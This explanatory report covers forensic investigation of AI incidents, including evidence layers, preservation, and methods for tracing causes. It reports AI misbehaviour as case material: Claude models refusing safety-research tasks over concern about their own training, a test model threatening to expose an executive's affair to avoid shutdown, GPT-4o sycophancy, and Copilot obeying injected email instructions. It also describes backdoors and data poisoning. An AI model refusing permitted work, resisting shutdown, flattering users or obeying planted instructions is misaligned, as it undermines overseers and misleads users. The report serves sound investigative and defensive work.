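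Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, took that worry into account. Their agent judges whether a customer has used fine-tuning to make a model harmful. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models, it caught 56.2% of the harmful ones. Malicious customers are probably rare, so many of those flagged could be innocent. If 10 of every 1,000 customers were malicious, the agent would catch about 6 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others.

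An incident investigator starts with evidence that something went wrong, but that doesn't mean the model was at fault. For example, if a clinic's AI assistant never received a doctor's letter, an auditor who searched the model for a hidden flaw and found one might wrongly blame that flaw for the accident.

#### The UK AISI's tests

The UK AISI has tested real models with nothing planted in them. For AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, researchers gave three Claude models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5) simulated work as research assistants inside an AI company. The researchers wanted to see whether the models would sabotage safety research, for example by weakening the controls on future models.

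None of the three did so in any of the tests. But Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with certain safety tasks, giving reasons such as concern about being involved in their own training. The person who asked can see a refusal but may not notice sabotage.

The main difficulty was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it has spotted a test may not behave well elsewhere. AISI built a more realistic simulation on top of Petri and ran it with ordinary tasks from its own staff's use of Claude. The models couldn't reliably tell these simulated tasks from real ones. When the researchers asked about the sabotage scenarios, however, the models could still distinguish those from ordinary work, so the tasks themselves revealed that it was a test.

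AISI also warns that these tests might not catch a capable model that would attempt sabotage only when confident of success. The result is therefore good evidence of how the models behave in scenarios like these, but weaker evidence of what they would do with a real opportunity.

Investigators have the advantage of studying what a model did when it had a real opportunity. That behaviour can still be ambiguous if the model's instructions described a simulation, as in Anthropic's three incidents. To determine whether a model knew it was doing wrong, investigators need tests of motive, which neither an impact ratio nor a count of sabotage attempts can replace.

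### What the three fields give each other

Red teams give investigators a list of things that can go wrong. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect red-teaming to inform which categories of cause investigators consider. If a red team has already shown that assistants like the clinic's will sometimes follow instructions hidden in a patient's letter, the investigator knows to look for hidden instructions.

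*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups the worrying results of such experiments into hidden objectives, concealed capabilities, self-preservation and harm as a means to another goal. In one experiment, a model read invented emails about an executive's affair and threatened to reveal it unless he cancelled plans to shut the model down. CSIS emphasises that researchers designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show that such behaviour is possible, but not how likely it is during ordinary use in a clinic.

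Audits can help an investigator judge how likely a possible cause is by recording how a system normally behaves. Suppose a clinic's last audit found that 2 of every 1,000 renewals lacked a nurse's approval, and the rate rose to 30 after the vendor's latest update. The investigator would suspect the update first. If the last audit had also found 30, the investigator would look for an older cause, and the clinic would have to explain why it had done nothing.

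This only works if the auditor recorded which version of the system the figures apply to. The New York audits are a poor model. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date of the tool's first use in 86% of them, although the law requires it. Without version numbers, they struggled to interpret changes between 2023 and 2024. Some employers or auditors also posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier record unless somebody had saved a copy. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers keep old audits available and send each new one to a central public collection, and both changes would help an investigator.

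Forensic findings can become tests for red teams and auditors. General tests can miss a fault that appears only in particular circumstances. Egler and colleagues found that harmful models looked relatively safe on standard questions until testers recreated the conditions that triggered the harmful behaviour. An investigator who has traced an incident to its cause knows which conditions to recreate. CSIS recommends that developers combine testing before release with monitoring and incident reports afterwards, because no laboratory can test every situation in which people will use a model.

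For the clinic, the new test might use 200 invented patients, each with a doctor's letter stopping a drug that the older record still lists. An agent like Anthropic's evaluation builder could probably write most of the cases. The vendor should first run them on the version of the assistant that caused the incident, because if that version passes, the test can't show that a later one is better.

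## What evidence does an AI system leave, and how is it preserved?

The vendor can test the old version of its assistant only if somebody kept it. The letters, settings and logs from the night of the incident are just as easy to lose, because a busy system keeps overwriting them. An investigator has to decide quickly what to save, and can save only what the companies involved are able and willing to hand over.

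Dehghantanha and Homayoun build their process model around that limit. They divide an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting, and set out what an investigator can do in each phase at each of three levels of access. An agent leaves different evidence from an image classifier, but they organise the model by access rather than by type of system because an investigator can't use evidence that is out of reach.

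### Three levels of access

- White-box access means having the model's weights and checkpoints, its training and fine-tuning data, and the settings its developer used to train it. The developer usually has this.
- Grey-box access means having the logs, prompts, retrieval store, tool-call records and settings of a deployment, without the model's weights or training data. A company that runs somebody else's model, like the clinic, usually has this.
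- Black-box access means having only the system's inputs and outputs, and their timing. An outside regulator often starts here.

An investigator's level of access depends on what they hold, not on who employs them, so a regulator that obtains the weights and training data has white-box access. Real cases fit these levels less neatly, because an investigator may have the weights but no training data, or the logs without the system prompt.

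Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the levels with their invented financial firm, whose assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The assistant comes from another company and uses a retrieval store, the clients' histories and a transaction tool that policy checks are supposed to guard.

Somebody may have slipped examples recommending the product into the fine-tuning data, planted a false document in the retrieval store, or hidden instructions in text that the assistant read. The cause could also be a model update or weak transaction checks.

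The firm has grey-box access, so it can collect the prompts, logs, customer histories, stored documents and records of the policy checks. It finds that the suspicious document in the retrieval store doesn't reproduce the steering on its own, and that the policy checks ran as configured. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the firm's account medium confidence. The checks could still be at fault, since a badly designed check can run as configured.

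The model provider has white-box access, so it can use training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a behaviour. With this method, it traces the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples. Dehghantanha and Homayoun assign high confidence to this finding.

The regulator begins with the reported outputs and whatever the firm supplies, then learns that the provider has already updated the model. It therefore has to work with a surrogate, an approximate copy built from the original's recorded behaviour. The surrogate helps it show that the steering was systematic, but the regulator has low confidence in any cause because it can't tell whether the problem was in the model or in what the model read.

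These ratings are part of the story, so they don't measure how well the methods work. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that training-data attribution is often approximate in large models and hard for outsiders to reproduce. A real firm might have to take the provider's word for a finding that decides which of them pays. In the example, the firm's final report deals with this sensibly by giving each claim its own confidence level.

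### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers have long collected evidence in order of volatility, starting with what will disappear soonest. The processor and memory come first, then disks and archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, with nine layers.

An accelerator is the chip that runs the model, usually a graphics processor (GPU). Its memory holds activations, which are the model's intermediate calculations, and a cache of earlier results so the model doesn't have to process the same text again. The context window is all the text the model receives at one time, including the system prompt, the conversation and any retrieved documents.

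| | Layer | What it can show | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory | What the model was computing when it acted | During the request or soon after, when new calculations overwrite it |
| 2 | The context window | Exactly what the model had in front of it | When the request ends, unless the software saves it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | What the agent sent and what came back | Immediately, unless somebody is recording the traffic |
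| 4 | Main memory of the machine running the agent | Prompts and working data that never reached the disk | When the program stops or the machine loses power |
| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | What the system received, when, and which model answered | When the software deletes old logs; they may never have existed |
| 6 | The retrieval store | Which documents the model could have received | Whenever somebody adds, edits or removes documents |
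| 7 | Saved tool-call records and agent memory | What the agent did and what it carried over from earlier tasks | When the agent or its software overwrites them |
| 8 | Weights and checkpoints | Whether the model itself tends to behave this way, and whether somebody altered it | When their holder deletes them |
| 9 | Training data and the model's history | Whether particular examples taught the behaviour | Rarely, though the developer may delete them |

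An investigator who arrives after the incident will usually find nothing in the top three layers unless somebody set up recording beforehand. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovering accelerator memory with current tools "largely aspirational".

If the machine is still on, its main memory is a more promising source of evidence than the disk. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) examines three programs that run language models on a personal computer. The researchers captured the computer's memory during conversations because a user's prompts may never reach the disk. Switching off a misbehaving agent's computer to stop the harm may therefore also destroy evidence.

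In practice, investigators should first collect the most volatile evidence within reach, even if something more durable would prove more. The order of the nine layers is better treated as a default than as a fixed sequence. For example, if the clinic reloads its patients' letters every night and its vendor keeps logs for a year, the investigator should copy the retrieval store before the logs, although the logs come earlier in the table.

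#### The evidence that the injured party can't reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's central observation is that the injured party often has the least access to the evidence most likely to explain an incident. The most volatile layers of evidence are lost unless someone was already recording them, and the developer usually keeps the most stable layers, which can show whether training caused the behaviour.

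In the financial example, the firm could examine every document and log it owned without finding the poisoned training examples. Its clients would have even less evidence, and the clinic's patient might have only a bottle of pills and a hospital bill.

The observation applies mainly to faults inside the model. If the doctor's letter never reached the assistant, the clinic could find this out from its own retrieval store. When the fault is inside the model, the clinic has to ask the provider for evidence, and there is no standard procedure for disclosing it.

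### How investigators preserve evidence

Preservation starts before anyone knows what the incident means. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on an Effective Altruism forum, recommends securing the logs, noting the model versions, restricting access to the records and writing down the full sequence of prompts and outputs. It also recommends keeping observations separate from interpretations, so that an early theory doesn't become the official account.

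#### Hashes and snapshots

To show that a file hasn't changed since they collected it, investigators calculate its hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters, and changing one letter of a transcript would almost certainly produce a completely different value. If H is the function, an investigator can later check that

H(file in court) = H(file when collected)

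This works as well for billions of weights as for a one-page prompt. It doesn't show that the file was accurate to begin with, because somebody could have edited the transcript before the investigator arrived. It also doesn't help if the same person can change both the file and the recorded hash. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, shows who vouched for the hash.

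Retrieval stores and agent memory are harder to preserve because they keep changing. The investigator has to take a dated snapshot, a complete copy at a known moment, and a late snapshot may include documents added after the assistant acted. Suppose the clinic's assistant sends the order on Monday night, a nurse notices on Tuesday that the doctor's letter is missing and uploads it, and the investigator copies the store on Thursday. The copy contains the letter, so the investigator could wrongly conclude that the assistant had found it and ignored it. A snapshot from before the upload, or a record of when each document arrived, would prevent the mistake.

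The chain of custody is the documented history of who held each piece of evidence and what they did to it. For the clinic's retrieval store, the first entry would record who copied it, from which machine, when, and the copy's hash. Each later transfer would get its own entry. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider chain of custody an unsolved problem for evidence that keeps changing. Even a complete record of who handled Thursday's copy wouldn't show what the store contained on Monday.

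#### When the model itself changes

An examiner who has copied a suspect's disk can return to the copy years later. The clinic can't do this with a commercial model because it never had a copy. If the provider updates or withdraws the model between the incident and the investigation, the clinic can no longer examine the version involved.

Suppose the clinic reruns the case 100 times after an unannounced model update, and the assistant waits for the nurse every time. The update might have fixed the fault, or the old model might also have waited, in which case the fault lay elsewhere. The clinic can't tell which from the reruns alone.

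Recording the version name that the provider reports is worthwhile, but a name doesn't prove which weights produced an answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for model version attestation, which would be verifiable, dated proof of what produced a particular output. It would have to tie the output to four things:

- the model version
- its configuration
- the state of the retrieval store
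- the serving context, meaning the software and conditions under which the model ran

They don't specify a design. One possibility is for the companies involved to sign a record with each output:

signed record = sign(H(output), H(weights), H(configuration), H(retrieval store), H(serving context), time)

The clinic would keep the record, and an investigator could later check whether a preserved model and set of documents matched that record. Several companies would have to cooperate, because the provider has the weights and either the vendor or the clinic controls the retrieval store.

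A provider's signature on a record of which model weights ran proves only that the provider made that claim. An independent party or tamper-resistant hardware would still have to confirm that those weights ran. The provider would also have to keep the old weights, because nobody can rebuild a model from its hash.

### Tests in the laboratory

Nobody has tested the process model on a body of real cases, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge, and they call it "a first scaffold". Two laboratory studies have tested two of its assumptions: that investigators can recover an AI model from the machine that ran it, and that an agent leaves usable records on disk.

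#### AI Psychiatry

Some models keep learning after deployment, so the developer's stored copy may differ from the one that failed. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that researchers at Georgia Tech and other universities built for this problem. The tool starts from a memory image, a copy of everything in a machine's main memory and GPU memory, taken while the model is loaded.

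The tool first finds the part of main memory that describes the model's structure. It then follows the addresses stored there to each layer's weights, which are often in GPU memory, and discards leftover data from earlier calculations. Finally, it loads the weights into an empty model with the same structure on the investigator's computer.

The researchers tried it on 30 models, covering five designs and six versions of the software used to build them. It recovered every weight in all 30, and every model ran again. Recovery took from about one minute to six hours.

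The researchers also simulated an investigation of a self-driving car that had misread a road sign. They gave 24 sign-recognition models a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model misread any sign carrying a particular mark. A test that needed the weights detected the backdoor in all 24 models, taking about an hour and a half each time. In four of them, it also reported a second backdoor that didn't exist. A test that used only inputs and outputs took between 41 and 58 hours and detected none of the backdoors.

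This supports Dehghantanha and Homayoun's view that access limits what an investigator can conclude. But Oygenblik and colleagues compared only one method of each kind, so a better black-box test might narrow the gap.

If the tool finds no vulnerability in the car's model, investigators still can't rule out the AI, because a model with no backdoor can misread a sign if its training was poor. The Conversation's *Forensics Tool ‘Reanimates’ the ‘Brains’ of AIs That Fail* (2025) goes too far in suggesting that they can rule it out and look for other causes, such as a faulty camera.

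All 30 models in the study classified images, road signs or film reviews, and the largest had 94.6 million weights, far fewer than a large language model. The tool recovers weights but not custom code, so a heavily modified model may not run again. The same group has since built ZEN, which recovers the code as well. Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026) report in *Achieving Zen* that it worked on all 21 models they tried, including Meta's language model Llama 3.

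With either tool, an investigator who has the right machine may be able to get the weights without the provider's cooperation. This changes little for the clinic, because its assistant uses a model on somebody else's servers, whose memory the clinic can't copy.

#### OpenClaw

Gruber and Hilgert tested what a grey-box investigator can find in their study of the personal assistant OpenClaw. They sorted the evidence into five categories, which they call planes:

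- Reasoning and cognition: the model's chain of thought, or whatever summary the provider releases.
- Identity and configuration: which model the agent uses, its instructions and its permissions, with backups of earlier settings.
- Knowledge and recall: daily memory files and notes about the user.
- Communication: messages and attachments, sometimes with the sender's name and account number.
- Actions and effects: tool calls and their results, scheduled jobs, and tasks the agent handed to helper agents.

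A single transcript can contain evidence from several of these categories, and can include material the user didn't see. With some models, OpenClaw shows the user only the final answer and hides the reasoning and tool calls, so an investigator can't assume the user knew what the agent had done.

When a user deletes a conversation, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from an index, so the transcript survives. But OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old when it starts up, so an investigator who restarts the agent to see how it works could erase the logs of the incident. Copying the disk first avoids this.

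The biggest gap was the context window, which OpenClaw doesn't save. Gruber and Hilgert could partly reconstruct what the model had been given from the transcript, which records the files the agent read or changed. But if the user had edited one of those files directly, the edit wouldn't appear in the transcript. In the clinic's case, an investigator might know which letters were on the disk but not be certain which ones the model received.

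Gruber and Hilgert tested whether their five categories would suit other systems by comparing them with published lists of evidence from AutoGen and the ChatGPT mobile app. All the AI-specific evidence on those lists fitted. This is encouraging, but they examined only OpenClaw themselves, on one operating system, and left out main memory and network traffic. Their categories work best as a checklist of where to look, and other agents may keep much less evidence.

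### What to record before an incident

Much of this evidence survives only if a company decided to keep it before anything went wrong. *When the AI lies to its own logs* (2026), a post on a security practitioner's blog, says that companies' incident plans rarely state what to preserve from an agent's memory, retrieved documents or tool calls.

Investigators should be able to replay an incident by returning the agent to the same situation, and later change one thing at a time to test for causes. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers working on model forensics, this requires at least the transcript and snapshots of the file system. The transcript alone isn't enough because an agent changes its surroundings as it works. If it deleted a file on Monday, a replay on Thursday would start without that file and might go differently from the first step.

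Software often modifies a prompt before sending it to the model. *Agent Incident Forensics* (2026), another practitioner's post, advises companies that can keep only one version of the prompt to log the one sent to the model. It also warns that companies often forget to record the settings that control how the software chooses among possible outputs.

One such setting is temperature. Lowering it makes the likeliest output likelier still. For a choice between two outputs with probabilities p and q at a temperature of 1, the odds at temperature T are

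odds = (p / q)^(1/T)

Suppose the 10% error rate assumed earlier for the clinic's assistant applies at a temperature of 1, so the odds that the assistant waits for the nurse are 9 to 1. If the investigator replays the case at 0.5, the odds become 9² = 81 to 1, and the fault appears about once in 82 runs instead of once in 10. The investigator could easily conclude that somebody had fixed the fault.

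For the clinic, a reasonable set of records would be:

- the full transcript of each run, with the prompt as sent and the reasoning if the provider releases it
- snapshots of the file system, including the agent's memory, from before each run
- dated versions of the retrieval store and the system prompt
- the reported model version, the temperature and the other settings
- every tool call and the response it received

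The last item matters because the pharmacy's system won't give the same answers next week. Recorded responses solve this only while the agent repeats its original calls. If the agent makes a new call during the replay, there is no recorded response to return. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that a language model could simulate one. A simulated response might differ from what the real pharmacy's system would have returned, so investigators would have to treat the result with caution.

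The clinic should also store all this where the assistant can't change it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, an engineer's blog post, points out that if an agent can alter its own history, any later conclusions are suspect.

#### The cost to privacy

The records that let investigators replay an incident also describe people's lives in detail. OpenClaw's files include the user's projects and preferences, photographs, voice notes and the names of people who sent messages. They also include access keys, which a thief could use to get into the user's other accounts. The clinic's records would contain diagnoses and doctors' letters, almost all of them about patients whose prescriptions went through without trouble.

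Deleting records early reduces the risk but may destroy the evidence. The steering in the financial example lasted several weeks, so a firm that kept transcripts for only seven days would have lost the earliest ones by the time anyone noticed. Some companies will also be legally required to keep logs, for example under the EU's AI Act.

Removing names and other details only partly solves the problem, because the details are part of the model's input. If the clinic removed drug names from its transcripts, it would protect its patients, but nobody could use them to find out why the assistant renewed the wrong drug.

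The clinic could instead encrypt the full records, restrict who can open them and delete them after a few months unless somebody reports a problem. It could give investigators redacted copies first and release the originals only if investigators need them for a replay. Patients would still have to trust the clinic to keep the archive secure, and if an injury came to light after the deletion date, the evidence would be gone.

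## How do investigators trace behaviour to its cause?

Once the clinic has saved its records, the investigator can work out why the assistant sent the order. Finding the cause closest to the harm is rarely enough. The assistant may have overlooked the doctor's letter, for example, but the clinic can't prevent a repeat until it knows why.

### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes, as investigators of human error in aviation do. It sorts the causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include the training, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the software that connects the model to its users and tools. Contextual factors are specific to one task, such as an unclear request or a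 tool that fails. Cognitive errors are errors of observation, understanding, decision-making or action.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain because something in the system or context usually leads to them. The clinic's assistant could have missed the letter (observation) or taken "stop the tablets" to mean a different drug (understanding). It could also have prioritised finishing the renewal over following the nurse rule (decision), or decided to save a draft but called the wrong function (action).

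Ezell and colleagues use these labels to describe behaviour, without claiming that an agent has a humanlike mind. They also count pursuing the wrong goal as a cognitive error, so that label alone doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake or deliberately disobeyed.

The framework has been applied to EchoLeak, a weakness researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to its users' email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it.

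The system factor was scaffolding that neither filtered out the malicious text nor stopped the data from leaving. The contextual factor was an inbox that any outsider could send text to. The cognitive error is less certain. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for its user's requests, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Microsoft's defences, none of which is public.

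The framework therefore gives investigators hypotheses and a list of records to request. It also shows who could have prevented the harm, since Microsoft can improve the filters and a customer can limit what the assistant reads.

### The competing explanations

An investigator who finds one plausible cause still has to rule out the others. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the main candidates, which would look like this at the clinic:

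| Possible cause | What happened | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Somebody added fine-tuning examples that teach the assistant to ignore doctors' letters | The model makes the same error without the fine-tuning |
| Injected instructions | A document that the assistant read contained hidden commands | The error persists after the investigator removes the text |
| Corrupted retrieval store | Somebody altered, added or deleted a patient's documents | A snapshot from that night shows the right documents |
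| Drift | The assistant has become less reliable since testing, perhaps because doctors now write their letters differently | The error rate has been the same since launch |
| Substituted model | A different model from the approved one answered | Verifiable records show that the approved model answered |
| Working as built | Nobody attacked the system and nothing broke, but its design led to the harm | The error disappears when the investigator reverses one of the changes above |

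The list also includes backdoors, as well as jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model out of its restrictions. It includes "working as built" so that investigators don't assume every incident is an attack.

A behaviour can have several causes at once. For example, a planted document may do harm only because the system prompt instructs the assistant to trust whatever it retrieves. Many causes also produce the same visible behaviour, so the investigator needs tests that give different results depending on which cause is responsible.

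### What each method can show

Exponent works backwards from the incident, through the model's behaviour and its data, to the software and the conditions of use. The tests that take the fewest resources usually come first.

#### Correlating logs

An investigator can compare logs to find out what the bad outputs have in common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this worked for a mostly harmless habit. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and later models used it even more.

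The logs showed that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in all the others:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

When OpenAI examined the training, it found that the reward for sounding nerdy tended to favour answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The Nerdy system prompt, which asked for playful language, could have caused the habit, but during training the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without that prompt.

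In March 2026, OpenAI removed the personality that correlated with goblin mentions, but GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause, and its training data contained many examples with goblins. An investigator who stopped at the correlation might have closed the case after removing the personality.

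Outsiders with enough logs can also correlate them. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. The symptoms closely matched Anthropic's own findings, but her logs could not show the changes inside Anthropic's software that caused them.

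#### Replay

Replay tests whether a suspected cause can produce the behaviour. If the fault appears in a proportion p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in all of n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the investigator replays the clinic's case 20 times, at the 10% error rate assumed earlier. The chance of seeing no fault is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so roughly one investigator in eight would wrongly clear the assistant. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the investigator needs

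n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28.4

which means 29 runs. A fault that appears in 1% of runs would take 299.

The same formula shows how little a clean result proves. If the fault rate were about 3%, 100 replays would still produce no fault 5% of the time (1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03). Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same rate. If the clinic renews 2,000 prescriptions a month, a 3% rate would mean 60 unapproved orders.

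Replay is more informative when the investigator changes one thing and compares the results, a method called counterfactual replay. Suppose the assistant fails in 20 of 200 runs with its original system prompt and in 2 of 200 with a clearer one. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 attempts, so the wording almost certainly matters. With only 20 runs of each, the investigator might have seen two failures with the original prompt and none with the clearer one, a difference that could easily be luck.

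According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers used this approach in April 2026, removing lines from Claude Code's system prompt to measure the effect of each one. They found that an instruction to keep replies short lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%, although several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with it.

Even a clear result shows only that the suspected cause can produce the behaviour in the replay. To establish that it did so during the incident, the investigator also needs to confirm from the logs that the cause was present at the time.

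#### Comparing model versions

If the trouble began after an update, the investigator can run the same cases on the old and new versions. Rare faults make this slow, so researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, found a way to exaggerate the difference. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025, uses the models' logits, which are the scores a model gives to each possible next piece of text before the software turns them into probabilities:

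amplified logits = new logits + α × (new logits − old logits)

The software then picks the next piece of text from the amplified scores. A larger α exaggerates the update more, at the risk of producing nonsense.

The researchers trained a small version of Meta's Llama model on data that was 5% bad medical advice, then asked it what to do about an unhappy marriage. The trained model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts, and the amplified version about once in 30. By the replay formula, an investigator would need almost 30,000 answers from the trained model to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, but only 89 from the amplified version.

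Goodfire stresses that the method can detect a behaviour but can't measure how common it is. The harmful answers come from an exaggerated model that no customer has used, so the investigator would still have to find the behaviour in the real model or its logs before blaming it for an incident. The method also requires the scores from both versions, which a customer like the clinic may not be able to get.

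#### Training data and internal activations

Comparing versions of a model can show that training introduced a problem, but not which training examples caused it. In Goodfire's 2026 paper *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, researchers tried to find the examples that caused a real fault in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model refused certain harmful requests but complied if the user added an instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

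The fault appeared during a stage of training that used about 378,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The researchers first recorded the model's activations while it processed answers that complied with harmful requests and answers that refused them. The average difference between the two gave them a list of numbers, b, that represented the fault. For each training pair, they calculated a similar list, d, from the difference between the better and worse answers. They then ranked the pairs by how closely d pointed in the same direction as b:

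similarity = (b · d) / (|b| × |d|)

A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation. In the highest-ranked pairs, the answer marked as better complied with a harmful or explicit request, and the other refused.

The researchers then tested the ranking by changing the data and repeating that stage of training:

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
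| Swap which answer counts as better in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from four of the 20 AI models that had written the answers | 84% |

They also tested the activations directly by adding b to those of the model from before this stage. The model began to comply with harmful requests, but only if the request included the extra instruction. This suggests that the pattern they had found influences the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

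Retraining gives much stronger evidence than a ranking alone. But the 30,000 pairs were about 8% of the data, and more than a third of the harmful answers remained after the researchers removed them. The pairs contributed to the fault, but we can't conclude from the experiment that any single pair caused it, or rule out other causes. The experiment also measured a tendency across 120 test requests, whereas an incident investigator has to explain a single act.

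Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to treat such results as indicators rather than automatic proof, partly because the results depend on the method's assumptions. Goodfire could check its results thoroughly because OLMo's developer publishes the model's training data and checkpoints. Few investigators could do the same, since normally only the developer of a commercial model could repeat its training.

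### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday, April 27. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

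#### How the explanation changed

OpenAI's public explanation changed twice in less than a week. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, first said the company had launched the GPT-4o update with a system message that had unintended effects. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows leaked copies of the two prompts side by side. The older prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, and Willison described it as the cause of the sycophancy.

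On April 29, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback during training. On May 2, OpenAI published a longer account that attributed it to a combination of changes to the training.

Changing the system prompt had reduced the problem, but this was weak evidence that the prompt had caused it. A prompt can restrain a habit that came from training, just as OpenAI later used an instruction to suppress goblins. Still, OpenAI's longer account doesn't rule out that the older prompt made the problem worse.

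#### What OpenAI thinks went wrong

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In a hypothetical example, an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5, and training makes flattery more likely.

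Restoring the old version was good evidence that the update was responsible, but it couldn't show which part of the update was. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It names three of them, which improved the use of feedback, memory and recent data. Testing every combination of just these three would mean training and examining eight models. OpenAI reports no such experiment and calls its explanation an "early assessment". The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI has the best access to the evidence, but it remains a hypothesis.

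#### Why the tests missed it

None of the tests that OpenAI required before launch measured sycophancy. The new version did well in standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that training had just begun to reward. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval, so the good result was little evidence that the answers were honest. OpenAI only hints at this problem when it says the test lacked the right signals.

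### Anthropic's three faults

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from the usual feedback, and it opened an investigation only when they persisted into late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the software and servers that run the models.

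| Fault | Began | What it did | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Sent some requests to servers intended for much longer inputs | Corrected the routing from September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code | Reversed the change on September 2 |
| Compiler bug | Late August | Sometimes removed the likeliest next word from consideration | Reversed the change on one model after another from September 4 |

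#### Misleading symptoms

The faults overlapped, and each affected different models and platforms at different rates. The result looked like random deterioration with no single cause.

At first, the routing error affected only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. By the replay formula, a tester would have needed to send 373 requests for a 95% chance that at least one went to the wrong server. The answer to that request might still have looked acceptable, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

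On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the error much more common. Complaints jumped that day, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with such a routine change. In the worst hour, two days later, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Users also gave contradictory reports. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed none. Investigators also couldn't assume that repeated runs were independent, because someone who asked a question 100 times in one conversation might have been testing the same server each time.

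#### The workaround that hid a bug

The compiler bug was the hardest to find. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, in this case Google's TPU. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely next word at a temperature of zero, a setting at which it should always choose that word, and they added a workaround.

In August 2025, the engineers traced this problem to rounding. Some steps in the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so the steps could give different results for which word was most likely. The engineers corrected this and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding a separate bug that sometimes made a fast method for finding the most likely words give completely wrong results.

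That bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. Investigators' own tools could therefore change the behaviour they were studying. The best evidence was a short piece of code that failed on the TPU but gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which ruled out the model's weights and the users' prompts as causes.

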